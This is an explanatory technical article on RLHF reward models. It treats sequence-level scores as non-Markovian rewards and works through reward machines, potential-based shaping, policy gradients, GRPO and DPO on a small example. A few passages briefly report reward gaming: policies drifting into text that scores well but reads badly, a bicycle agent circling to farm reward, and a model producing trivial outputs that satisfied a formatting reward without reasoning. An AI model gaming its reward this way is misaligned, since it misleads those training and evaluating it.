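# Sequence-Level Reward Models in Language-Model RLHF as Non-Markovian Reward Learning

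## What a non-Markovian reward is, and how a reward model scores a response

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which answer people prefer. The reward model usually takes in a prompt and a complete response and returns a single number as the score. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT's release and describes it as now one of several stages of post-training, which turns a raw language model into a usable assistant.

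A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The reward model scores the text once, after the last token, and the score depends on the whole text. Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that the reward at each step is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. A non-Markovian reward depends on earlier events that the current state does not record. Researchers in planning and robotics have studied such rewards since the 1990s. How much of their work applies to language models depends partly on how one describes the score. One can treat it as the reward for a single large action, as a Markovian reward on a state that holds all the text so far, or as a reward that depends on a small memory of the text.

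### States, actions and returns

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a,s')$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At each step an agent observes the state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for picking: it gives each action a probability in each state. The return from step $t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come,

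$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

and the value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The related quantity $Q^\pi(s,a)$ fixes the first action as well. An optimal policy has the highest achievable value in every state.

Lambert illustrates the model with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. Whether the room reached 69 degrees by warming up or by cooling down makes no difference to the reward. The usual algorithms exploit exactly this. The optimal $Q$-values satisfy the Bellman equation,

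$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right],$$

so an algorithm can work out the worth of a state once and reuse the answer for every path that leads there.

### When the reward depends on history

In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) considered a robot that earns a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for coffee beforehand. The robot's position and the cup in its hand do not determine whether it has earned the reward. For such cases, they defined a decision process with non-Markovian reward, which keeps the states, actions and transition probabilities of an MDP but makes the reward a function $R(\langle s_0, \dots, s_n\rangle)$ of the whole sequence of states up to the present. Policies also map histories to actions, because the best action may depend on whether a request came earlier. Later work, such as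 *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026), lets the history include actions too. The Bellman equation no longer holds on the original states, because the same state can have different values after different histories.

Whether a reward is non-Markovian depends on how the state is described. In Gaon and Brafman's version of the coffee example, from *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019), the reward is non-Markovian "if the state only records current requests and deliveries". The same reward becomes Markovian if the state also records whether a request is still outstanding.

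Bacchus and colleagues turned this remedy into a general construction. They attach to each state a label that summarises the relevant history, so that the enlarged process has the same dynamics and rewards as the original. An optimal policy for the enlarged MDP then gives an optimal policy for the original problem. Over a limited number of steps, the complete history always works as a label, but the number of states then grows exponentially with the number of steps. A much smaller label is often enough. For example, a reward for having visited some goal at any time in the past needs a single bit. Other rewards need a longer record. To reward a condition that held exactly $n$ steps ago, the label has to record whether the condition held at each of the last $n$ steps, which gives $2^n$ possible records.

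### A small example

Suppose a user asks how to clear a drain with caustic soda. A response consists of exactly three segments, each a warning (W, "wear gloves and goggles"), an instruction (I, "pour the soda into the drain") or filler (F, "blocked drains are a common nuisance"). The response scores 1 if it contains an instruction and a warning comes before the first instruction, and 0 otherwise. An actual reward model can return any real number and contains no explicit rule like this one, which stands in for one preference the model might learn.

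With three choices in each of three places, there are 27 possible responses. Six of them score 1: WIW, WII, WIF, WWI, WFI and FWI. The response IWI scores 0 because its first instruction comes before the warning, and WWW scores 0 because it contains no instruction. A prefix is the prompt together with the part of the response written so far. There are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 prefixes, including the empty one (the prompt alone) and the 27 complete responses.

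The last segment alone does not determine the score. FWI and FFI both end in an instruction, but the first scores 1 and the second 0. Four of the nine responses that end in an instruction score 1, as does one of the nine that end in a warning (WIW) and one of the nine that end in filler (WIF). The last two segments do not determine the score either, since WFI and FFI both end in FI but only WFI scores 1. Counting the segments of each type is also not enough, because WIF and IWF contain the same three segments and only WIF scores 1. So if the state records only the position in the response and the latest segment, this score is a non-Markovian reward.

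### Reward machines

Most of what the score depends on is a very small amount of information, and a reward machine is a way of writing that information down. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a finite-state machine that reads high-level events and outputs rewards. In its simple form it consists of a finite set of machine states $U$ with an initial state $u_0$, possibly some terminal states, a function $\delta_u$ that gives the next machine state from the current one and the events that have just occurred, and a function $\delta_r$ that gives the reward for that step. (In the general form $\delta_r$ returns a whole reward function over environment transitions, of which a single number is a special case.)

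The machine takes its input from a labelling function $L(s,a,s')$, which maps each transition to the set of events that occurred in it. For a robot in an office grid, the events might be "picked up coffee", "reached the office" and "broke a decoration". In the small example, the labels W, I and F are given, but for text the function would have to recognise warnings and instructions in free prose. Olivieri and colleagues complain that users normally have to write this function by hand and that researchers then treat it as a black box, which invites errors and makes it harder to reuse a specification on another task.

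A machine for the small example can give the reward at the first instruction, when the outcome is settled. It needs three states: nothing yet, warned, and decided. Each cell below shows the next state and the reward.

| Current state | Reads W | Reads I | Reads F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Warned, 0 | Decided, 0 | Nothing yet, 0 |
| Warned | Warned, 0 | Decided, 1 | Warned, 0 |
| Decided | Decided, 0 | Decided, 0 | Decided, 0 |

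The machine needs at least three states. An instruction earns 1 after a warning but nothing at the start or after an unwarned instruction, so the state after a warning must be separate from the other two. Those two must also be separate from each other, because a warning followed by an instruction earns 1 from the start, but nothing can earn a reward after an unwarned instruction.

If the machine gives a reward only when the response is over, as a reward model does, it reads an end marker after the third segment and must output 1 or 0 at that point. The "decided" state is no longer enough, because it covers both responses that succeeded and responses that failed. The machine needs a fourth state to record success. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) shows the same effect in a mining game. The player must find equipment, then ore, then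 reach the market, where the reward is 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. Because the reward comes only at the market, the machine needs separate states for "carrying gold" and "carrying platinum".

To make the reward Markovian, one adds the machine's state to the environment's state. Toro Icarte and colleagues form a product MDP whose states are pairs $(s,u)$. When the environment moves from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, the pair moves to

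$$\big(s',\; \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s'))\big)$$

with the same probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$, and the reward depends only on the current pair and the transition. Any policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the original problem, so standard algorithms apply again. In the small example, a state that records position and latest segment has ten values, one for the empty start and three for each of three positions. Pairing them with the three machine states gives thirty combinations, of which sixteen can actually arise. The complete text so far would take forty.

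Reward machines cannot express every history-dependent reward. A reward machine can express any Markovian reward with a single state, and it can express a history-dependent reward if the reward only distinguishes histories by a finite set of regular expressions, the patterns that finite-state machines recognise. Toro Icarte and colleagues give counting as the standard exception, since a machine with finitely many states cannot keep an exact, unbounded count of visits. For text of bounded length, a large enough machine always exists because it could have one state for each prefix, but its size is the practical difficulty.

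### From comparisons to a score

In RLHF, developers learn the reward from data instead of writing it by hand. They first train a pretrained language model on example answers until it follows instructions. They then collect comparisons, fit the reward model to them, and train the language model against the fitted scores. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI recipe that shaped most later ones, used about 10,000 example answers, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Leading models now go through many more rounds and stages, but the reward model has kept its basic form.

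That form comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each item in a comparison has a latent strength and that the chance of preferring one item is its share of the two strengths. Writing the strengths as exponentials of scores gives, for a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

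Here $r_\theta$ is the reward model with parameters $\theta$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training maximises the probability of the choices that people actually made. If $y_c$ is the response that the labeller chose and $y_r$ the one that the labeller rejected, the loss on that pair is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

In the small example, suppose FWI scores 1 and FFI scores 0. A labeller whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model prefers FWI with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 73%. The loss is about 0.31 when the labeller chooses FWI and about 1.31 in the other 27% of cases, when the labeller chooses FFI. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 5 and 4 would fit the data equally well. Comparisons also leave other features of the reward undetermined.

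The reward model is usually a language model with one extra linear layer. In the default setup Lambert describes, the network processes the prompt and response, and the extra layer converts its internal state at the last non-padding token, normally the end-of-sequence token, into a single number. The network computes its state at each token from that token and all earlier ones, so the final score can depend on anything in the text, including whether a warning comes before or after an instruction. The loss does not directly train the model to score partial responses.

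Two related kinds of reward model produce intermediate scores. An outcome reward model predicts at every token whether the final answer will be correct, and a process reward model grades each step of a chain of reasoning. Both learn from correctness labels for answers or steps. A sequence-level reward model, which Lambert calls the standard kind, learns from comparisons of whole responses and gives each response one score.

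### The score inside reinforcement learning

Once the reward model is fixed, the language model becomes the policy, and training raises its average score. A second term holds it back. Reward models are imperfect stand-ins for human judgement, and a policy that chases the score without restraint tends to drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

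$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Running a step-by-step algorithm on this objective requires states and actions. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, define these in a token-level MDP. The state $s_t$ is the prefix, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and the next state is the prefix with that token appended. Transitions are deterministic, since the randomness lies in the choice of prompt and in the policy. An episode starts with a prompt and stops at the end-of-sequence token. There is usually no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), so a reward's position in the response does not affect its weight. If we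 treat each segment in the small example as a token, the 40 prefixes are all the states except the terminal state that follows the end marker.

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum over tokens, and the KL penalty splits into one term per token. The reward at step $t$ is then

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \;+\; \begin{cases} r_\theta(x,y) & \text{if } a_t \text{ is the end-of-sequence token,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

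Rafailov and colleagues write the $\log \pi$ term as a separate bonus for the policy's randomness, which is equivalent in expectation. With $\beta = 0.1$, a token to which the policy gives probability 0.4 and the reference policy 0.2 incurs a penalty of about 0.07. Because the penalty applies at every step, the total reward is not sparse, even though the reward model contributes nothing before the last token. The penalty does not measure the response's quality.

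The classic algorithm for this stage is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It trains another network, the value function, to predict from each prefix how much reward is still to come, and uses those predictions to evaluate individual tokens. Rafailov and colleagues see a contradiction in fitting the reward to whole responses, as if each were a single choice, and then optimising it token by token. The contradiction concerns how actions are counted more than it concerns the objective. With no discounting, an episode's rewards add up to the score minus the summed penalties, whether each action is a token or a whole response.

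### Potential-based shaping

A reward that comes only at the end gives an algorithm little feedback, so practitioners have long added extra rewards along the way, but these can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius and collected the reward on every lap.

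Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which additions are safe. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add its discounted change at each step. Then

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q'^{*}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

The shift $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in a given state, so it does not change the ranking of actions or the optimal policies. To prove this, one subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the Bellman equation for $r$, then adds and subtracts $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the expectation, which gives the Bellman equation for $r'$. Without discounting, the potential of the terminal state must be zero. A cyclist who rides away from the goal now loses the reward gained by riding towards it, and riding in a full circle earns nothing extra. Ng and colleagues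 also proved that, without further assumptions about the process, any other change except rescaling the reward by a positive factor may make a worse policy look optimal.

In the token-level MDP, the terms added by shaping cancel along the response, leaving only $-\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the potential of the prompt alone. Shaping therefore changes the total reward of every response to a given prompt by the same amount, so comparing two of these responses cannot show whether the reward was shaped.

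The two machines for the small example differ by such a potential. Let $\Phi$ be 1 on every prefix that already contains a properly warned first instruction, and 0 everywhere else, including the terminal state. For the response WIF followed by the end marker, the machine that gives its reward only at the end gives rewards of 0, 0, 0, 1. The changes in potential are 0, 1, 0, −1. Adding them gives 0, 1, 0, 0, which are the three-state machine's rewards. The potential has to be a function of the state, so the state must record whether the response succeeded. The prefix and the four-state machine's state both record this, but the latest segment and the three-state machine's "decided" state do not.

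## First view: the whole response is one action

If the whole response counts as a single step, the prompt is the state, the finished response is the action, and the score is the reward for that action. This is a contextual bandit problem, in which a learner sees a context, chooses one action and receives a reward, and the choice has no effect on which context comes next. Potential-based shaping moves reward between the steps of a response, so it can't do that here, where there is only one step.

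### The case for a single action

*CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents this description alongside the token-level one. In its response-level MDP, the state is the prompt alone and the episode ends after one action. The reward $r_\theta(x,y)$ depends only on the current state and action. There are no earlier ones, so the Markov question does not arise. In the small example, the learner has 27 actions, six of which receive a reward of 1. The order of warning and instruction is a property of the chosen action, like its length.

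Treating the whole response as one action, rather than each token, does not change the best policy. Nothing outside the model acts while it writes, so the states are isomorphic to the sequences of actions, as *REBEL* (2024) notes. Any distribution over responses factors into token probabilities, so both descriptions allow the same policies. The total reward is also the same under both.

*Back to Basics* (2024) concludes that modelling partial responses is unnecessary, because the only reward for each token before the last is its KL term. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies the main appeal of the one-action view as the absence of unknown dynamics for the learner to explore, and the drawback as sparse feedback. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) cites theoretical work that takes the same view, formalising RLHF as a contextual bandit with a KL constraint. The view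 holds for a single response but fails once a user replies or a tool returns a result partway through an episode, because something outside the model then affects what happens next.

### Origins in machine translation

Treating the whole output as one action predates RLHF for chatbots. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, imagined a user who rates a translation without supplying a correct one. The learner proposes one translation and observes only its loss. "Structured" means that the output, though a single choice, is built from parts. They simulated the user with BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with a reference translation, and hid the references from the learner. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017) points out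 that ordinary supervised training is impossible in this setting because the learner has no correct translation to imitate.

Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, applied the method to neural networks. They took a French-to-English model trained on European Parliament text and adapted it to news commentary and TED talks. In each round, the model read a sentence, sampled one translation and received one number as feedback. Training on simulated feedback improved the model by 4.08 BLEU points on news commentary and 5.89 on TED talks. They also described a version that learns from preferences between two sampled translations.

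Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, finds "no marked algorithmic difference" between this procedure and RLHF. That is fair for the learning algorithm, but the translation experiments computed the score from reference translations, whereas RLHF gets it from a reward model that may be wrong.

### The gradient of a sequence score

Let $R(x,y)$ be the total reward of a response, meaning the reward model's score minus any KL penalty. For a given prompt, training tries to raise the average

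$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. Changing them changes the probability of each response, so the gradient is

$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The second step uses $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$. The KL penalty also depends on $\theta$, but the extra term is a multiple of $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi_\theta]$, which is zero because probabilities sum to 1. The right-hand side is an average over the policy's responses, so one can estimate it by sampling responses and scoring them. Ronald Williams published this algorithm, called REINFORCE, in 1992.

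Tokens enter only at the last step, when the log-probability splits into a sum over them:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the prefix before token $y_t$. Every token's gradient carries the same factor, the total score. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true gradient on average, and it needs no per-token reward. Lambert reaches the same formula from the token side, where the transition probabilities drop out because they do not depend on $\theta$.

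In the small example, suppose the policy keeps one adjustable number, a logit, for each possible next segment after each prefix, and that all the logits start equal, so each segment has probability 1/3. The average score is 6/27, or 2/9. Five of the nine responses that start with a warning score 1, compared with one of the nine that start with filler and none of the nine that start with an instruction. Averaged over all 27 responses, the formula gives gradients of +1/9 for the warning's logit at the start, −1/27 for filler and −2/27 for an instruction. The policy therefore learns to open with a warning, even though the first segment has no reward of its own.

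### The response-level reward theorem

Perhaps the true reward arrives bit by bit, as some words help the reader and others do not, and the single score merely adds it up. He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, prove that this would make no difference to the average gradient. Suppose each token has a true but unknown reward $r(s_t,y_t)$ and the response's score is their discounted sum,

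$$R(x,y) = \sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\, r(s_t,y_t).$$

Suppose also that the responses come from the current policy and that each token is simply appended to the prefix. Then, whatever the token rewards and the discount factor,

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y') \,\big|\, y' \text{ shares its first } t \text{ tokens with } y\big]\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

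The usual policy gradient weights each token by the expected sum of rewards from that token onwards. The earlier rewards depend only on the prefix, so adding them to the weight leaves the average gradient unchanged. The weight is then the expected score of the whole response. The sampled response $y$ is one of the possible $y'$, so its score is an unbiased estimate of that expectation. Using this estimate gives the earlier formula, with the same score on every token.

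The condition on the sum is easy to meet formally by assigning the whole score to the last token and zero to the rest. The condition matters when the reward model misses part of what makes a response good, because the theorem then gives an unbiased gradient of the wrong score. The condition on sampling fails when an algorithm reuses a batch of responses for several updates, as PPO often does, and the algorithm then has to correct for the change in the policy. He and colleagues report no experiments, and they define the "capability of token-level modeling" as having an unbiased gradient, so their "all you need" claim is about the gradient's average.

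### From GRPO to filtered fine-tuning

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, puts the same weight on every token in practice. For each prompt it samples a group of $K$ responses, scores them, and gives each one an advantage, a measure of how far it beats the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}.$$

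It then maximises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big].$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ in that response under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Clipping stops the update from pushing this ratio further once it has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in the favoured direction. Unlike PPO, GRPO needs no value function.

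Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that training this way is close to supervised fine-tuning. They attribute the resemblance to two structural assumptions, that the state is only the history of actions and that the algorithm spreads the final reward evenly over the tokens. They consider tasks where a verifier, a program that checks the answer, gives a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one.

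The reduction first drops the KL term, because other researchers found it had little effect, and then assumes that all the ratios lie within the clipping range, so clipping does nothing. Since $A_i$ is the same for every token in a response, it moves outside the sum over tokens. With rewards of only 1 and 0, all correct responses to a prompt share one positive advantage and all incorrect ones share one negative advantage. In a group of nine with two correct, these are about 1.87 and −0.53. The update raises the log-probability of tokens in correct responses and lowers that of those in incorrect ones.

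Filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning does much the same. The model writes responses, a verifier sorts them, and the model trains on the correct ones before writing more. Samineni and colleagues also tested a version that trains the model to avoid the incorrect responses. They used two small Qwen models and two tasks: GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. The accuracies, in per cent, were as follows:

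| Task and model | GRPO | Filtered, correct only | Filtered, correct and incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 55.87 | 51.71 | 55.72 |
| GSM8K, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 78.24 | 74.98 | 76.37 |
| Countdown, Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 37.73 | 44.01 | 37.86 |
| Countdown, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 71.43 | 53.57 | 65.89 |

On GSM8K, the version trained on both correct and incorrect responses stayed within two points of GRPO. On Countdown, it matched GRPO for the smaller model and fell 5.5 points short for the larger. Training on incorrect responses alone worked on GSM8K but scored zero on Countdown. The largest gap came from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on GSM8K and tested on the harder MATH-500 problems, where filtered fine-tuning reached 49.4% and GRPO 34.0%. That 15-point difference is too large for two methods that are supposed to be equivalent, though Samineni and colleagues describe the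 result as only "slightly higher".

The closeness elsewhere follows from the filtered method's weights, which are +0.5 for correct responses and −0.5 for incorrect ones. With rewards of 1 and 0, the weight is $R - 0.5$, so the method is REINFORCE with a constant subtracted from the reward, and the constant does not change the average gradient. Apart from the length factor, one can equally describe this "supervised" method as the simplest form of reinforcement learning. A preference-trained reward model returns a range of scores, so responses no longer fall into two classes and a plain filter loses information.

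Dropping the two terms also calls for more caution than the derivation suggests. In Samineni and colleagues' runs, removing the KL term lowered GRPO's score by less than 1.5 points in three of the four cases and raised it by 4.7 in the other. However, their filtered runs kept clipping and the probability ratios, so they did not test the fully simplified update. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on mathematics problems without the KL term, and GRPO collapsed partway through training. Clipping affected only about 1% of the ratios, yet plain policy-gradient runs without it degenerated into trivial outputs that earned the formatting reward but contained no reasoning.

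### What each assumption contributes

Treating the prefix as the state makes the bandit description possible, but it does not determine how an algorithm should weight tokens. PPO uses the same states but gives each token its own advantage. The resemblance to supervised fine-tuning comes from using one weight for the whole response and a binary reward.

Samineni and colleagues say that spreading the reward evenly relaxes the usual premise of choosing each action by its expected future return. That is right for a single update but not on average, because a uniform weight still favours segments that lead to better endings. He and colleagues' theorem implies this, and the gradients for the opening segment showed it.

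They also attribute growing response length to spreading the advantage evenly across tokens. In GRPO, an incorrect response with an advantage of −0.53 has a per-token weight of −0.0053 at 100 tokens and −0.0013 at 400. Each token's update is therefore weaker in long incorrect responses and stronger in short correct ones. On Countdown, the average length of incorrect responses first fell and then rose substantially under GRPO and under filtered fine-tuning on both correct and incorrect responses. It stayed level when training used only correct responses.

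The factor $1/|y_i|$ causes this bias. The sequence-level gradient gives every token the full score, without dividing by length. Lambert remarks that this averaging comes from common implementation practice and is "not in a formal derivation of the loss". With a fixed baseline $b$, dividing by length amounts to replacing the score $R$ with $(R-b)/|y|$. This rewards short successes more than long ones and penalizes long failures less than short ones, so it is a different reward for the same single action. An algorithm can weight every token equally without this factor, and the variant Dr. GRPO removes it.

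### Variance and shared beginnings

An unbiased gradient estimate can still be very noisy. In the small example, the gradient for the opening warning's logit averages 0.11, but the estimate from one sampled response has a standard deviation of 0.27. Kreutzer and colleagues found the same problem in translation and reduced the noise by subtracting a quantity correlated with it. That quantity is usually a baseline, an estimate of the average score. Subtracting 2/9 from every score in the small example lowers the standard deviation to 0.22 and leaves the average at 0.11. GRPO uses the group's mean score as its baseline, and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) uses the average score of the other sampled responses.

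Both methods use the same baseline at every position. After the prefix WI, all three possible endings score 1, so the choice of last segment doesn't affect the score. But if the sampled response is WIF, the update without a baseline still raises the logit for filler by 2/3 and lowers the other two by 1/3 each. Samples of WIW and WII cancel these changes on average. Subtracting the baseline of 2/9 only shrinks each change to 7/9 of its size. A baseline of 1, the average score after WI, would remove the changes entirely, but finding it requires knowing that WIW, WII and WIF share a beginning, which a list of 27 separate actions does not show.

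He and colleagues accept this point, although their theorem favours response-level scores. They recommend a baseline for each prefix and expect PPO, which learns one, to outperform GRPO and RLOO. They call their baseline near-optimal, but their derivation assumes that the expected score and the log-probability gradient are independent, which would make the policy gradient zero. Their evidence is indirect because it compares PPO with an iterative form of direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model and differs from PPO in far more than the baseline. On the CodeContests programming benchmark, earlier researchers measured a pass rate of 22.4% for PPO and 3.2% for the iterative method.

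A defender of the bandit view can reply that a baseline is a tool for estimation. It does not change the reward or the best policy, and it requires no reward before the end. A language model also builds each response from token probabilities, so it does not learn 27 separate actions. Making an opening warning more likely raises the total probability of all nine responses that start with one. Pretraining has already concentrated the model's probability on plausible responses, so the model does not have to search all possible strings.

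Experiments give this reply some support. Samineni and colleagues measured 81.9% for PPO, 82.4% for GRPO and 83.7% for filtered fine-tuning on GSM8K with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, so PPO's learned value for every prefix brought no visible gain there. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) compares whole responses, sentences, shorter segments and tokens as the unit of action in PPO, with a separate reward model for each. Segments did better than whole responses, but not every way of dividing the response did.

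## Second view: every prefix is a state, so the reward is Markovian

Once a response is treated as several actions, an algorithm needs a way to evaluate a partial response. The token-level MDP provides one, because each prefix is a state and each state has a value. The reward model's score is a Markovian reward in this MDP, because it arrives on the step that ends the response, when the state already contains the whole text.

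Rafailov and colleagues adopt this view to remove the mismatch between a reward model fitted to whole responses and an algorithm, PPO, that values every prefix. PPO gets its token-level advantages from Generalized Advantage Estimation, as *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (2024) describes. This method adds up the rewards and the changes in predicted value from one prefix to the next. To bring the two stages into line, Rafailov and colleagues write the Bradley-Terry model in terms of token rewards:

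$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s^c_t,a^c_t) - \sum_t r(s^r_t,a^r_t)\Big).$$

The usual reward model is the case where every token but the last has zero reward. A method designed for the bandit setting has been shown to solve the token-level problem too.

### Direct preference optimization

That method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports that DPO performs as well as PPO-based methods or better, with almost no tuning.

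DPO starts from the KL-penalised objective of the first section. If the response is a single action, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the optimal policy as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean scoring every possible response. But one can solve the equation for the reward,

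$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

and put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\Big).$$

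### The same loss, token by token

With tokens as actions, the optimal policy depends on the total future reward, so the derivation has to pass through $Q^*$. In the KL-penalised problem, the optimal policy is "soft", meaning that it favours better tokens without always choosing the best:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad V^*(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q^*(s,a)}{\beta}\Big).$$

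As $\beta$ shrinks, $V^*$ approaches the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation. The next prefix is certain once the model has chosen a token, so the Bellman equation needs no expectation:

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}),$$

with $V^* = 0$ once the response has ended. Taking the logarithm of the policy gives $\beta\log\pi^* = Q^* - V^*$, and substituting the Bellman equation for $Q^*$ gives

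$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The right-hand side is the token's reward after potential-based shaping with $V^*$ as the potential. Along a response the values cancel in pairs, leaving

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = V^*(s_0) + \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The prompt's value $V^*(s_0)$, which equals $\beta\log Z(x)$, is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it drops out of the preference model, just as $Z(x)$ did. The token log-ratios sum to the log-ratio of the whole response, so the loss is identical to the original one. The token-level derivation also gives a meaning to each token's log-ratio.

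The small example has numbers for all of this. Let $\beta = 1$, let the reference policy give each segment probability 1/3, and put the whole score at the end. The soft value of the prompt is 0.32. It rises to 0.67 after an opening warning, and falls to 0.17 after opening filler and to 0 after an opening instruction. The optimal policy's log-ratios for two of the responses are:

| Response | First segment | Second segment | Third segment | Sum |
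|---|---|---|---|---|
| FWI (scores 1) | F: −0.15 | W: +0.28 | I: +0.55 | 0.68 |
| FFI (scores 0) | F: −0.15 | F: −0.17 | I: 0.00 | −0.32 |

Each sum is the score minus the prompt's value of 0.32. The sums differ by 1, as the scores do, so the policy implies the same 73% preference for FWI.

### Rewards and Q-functions

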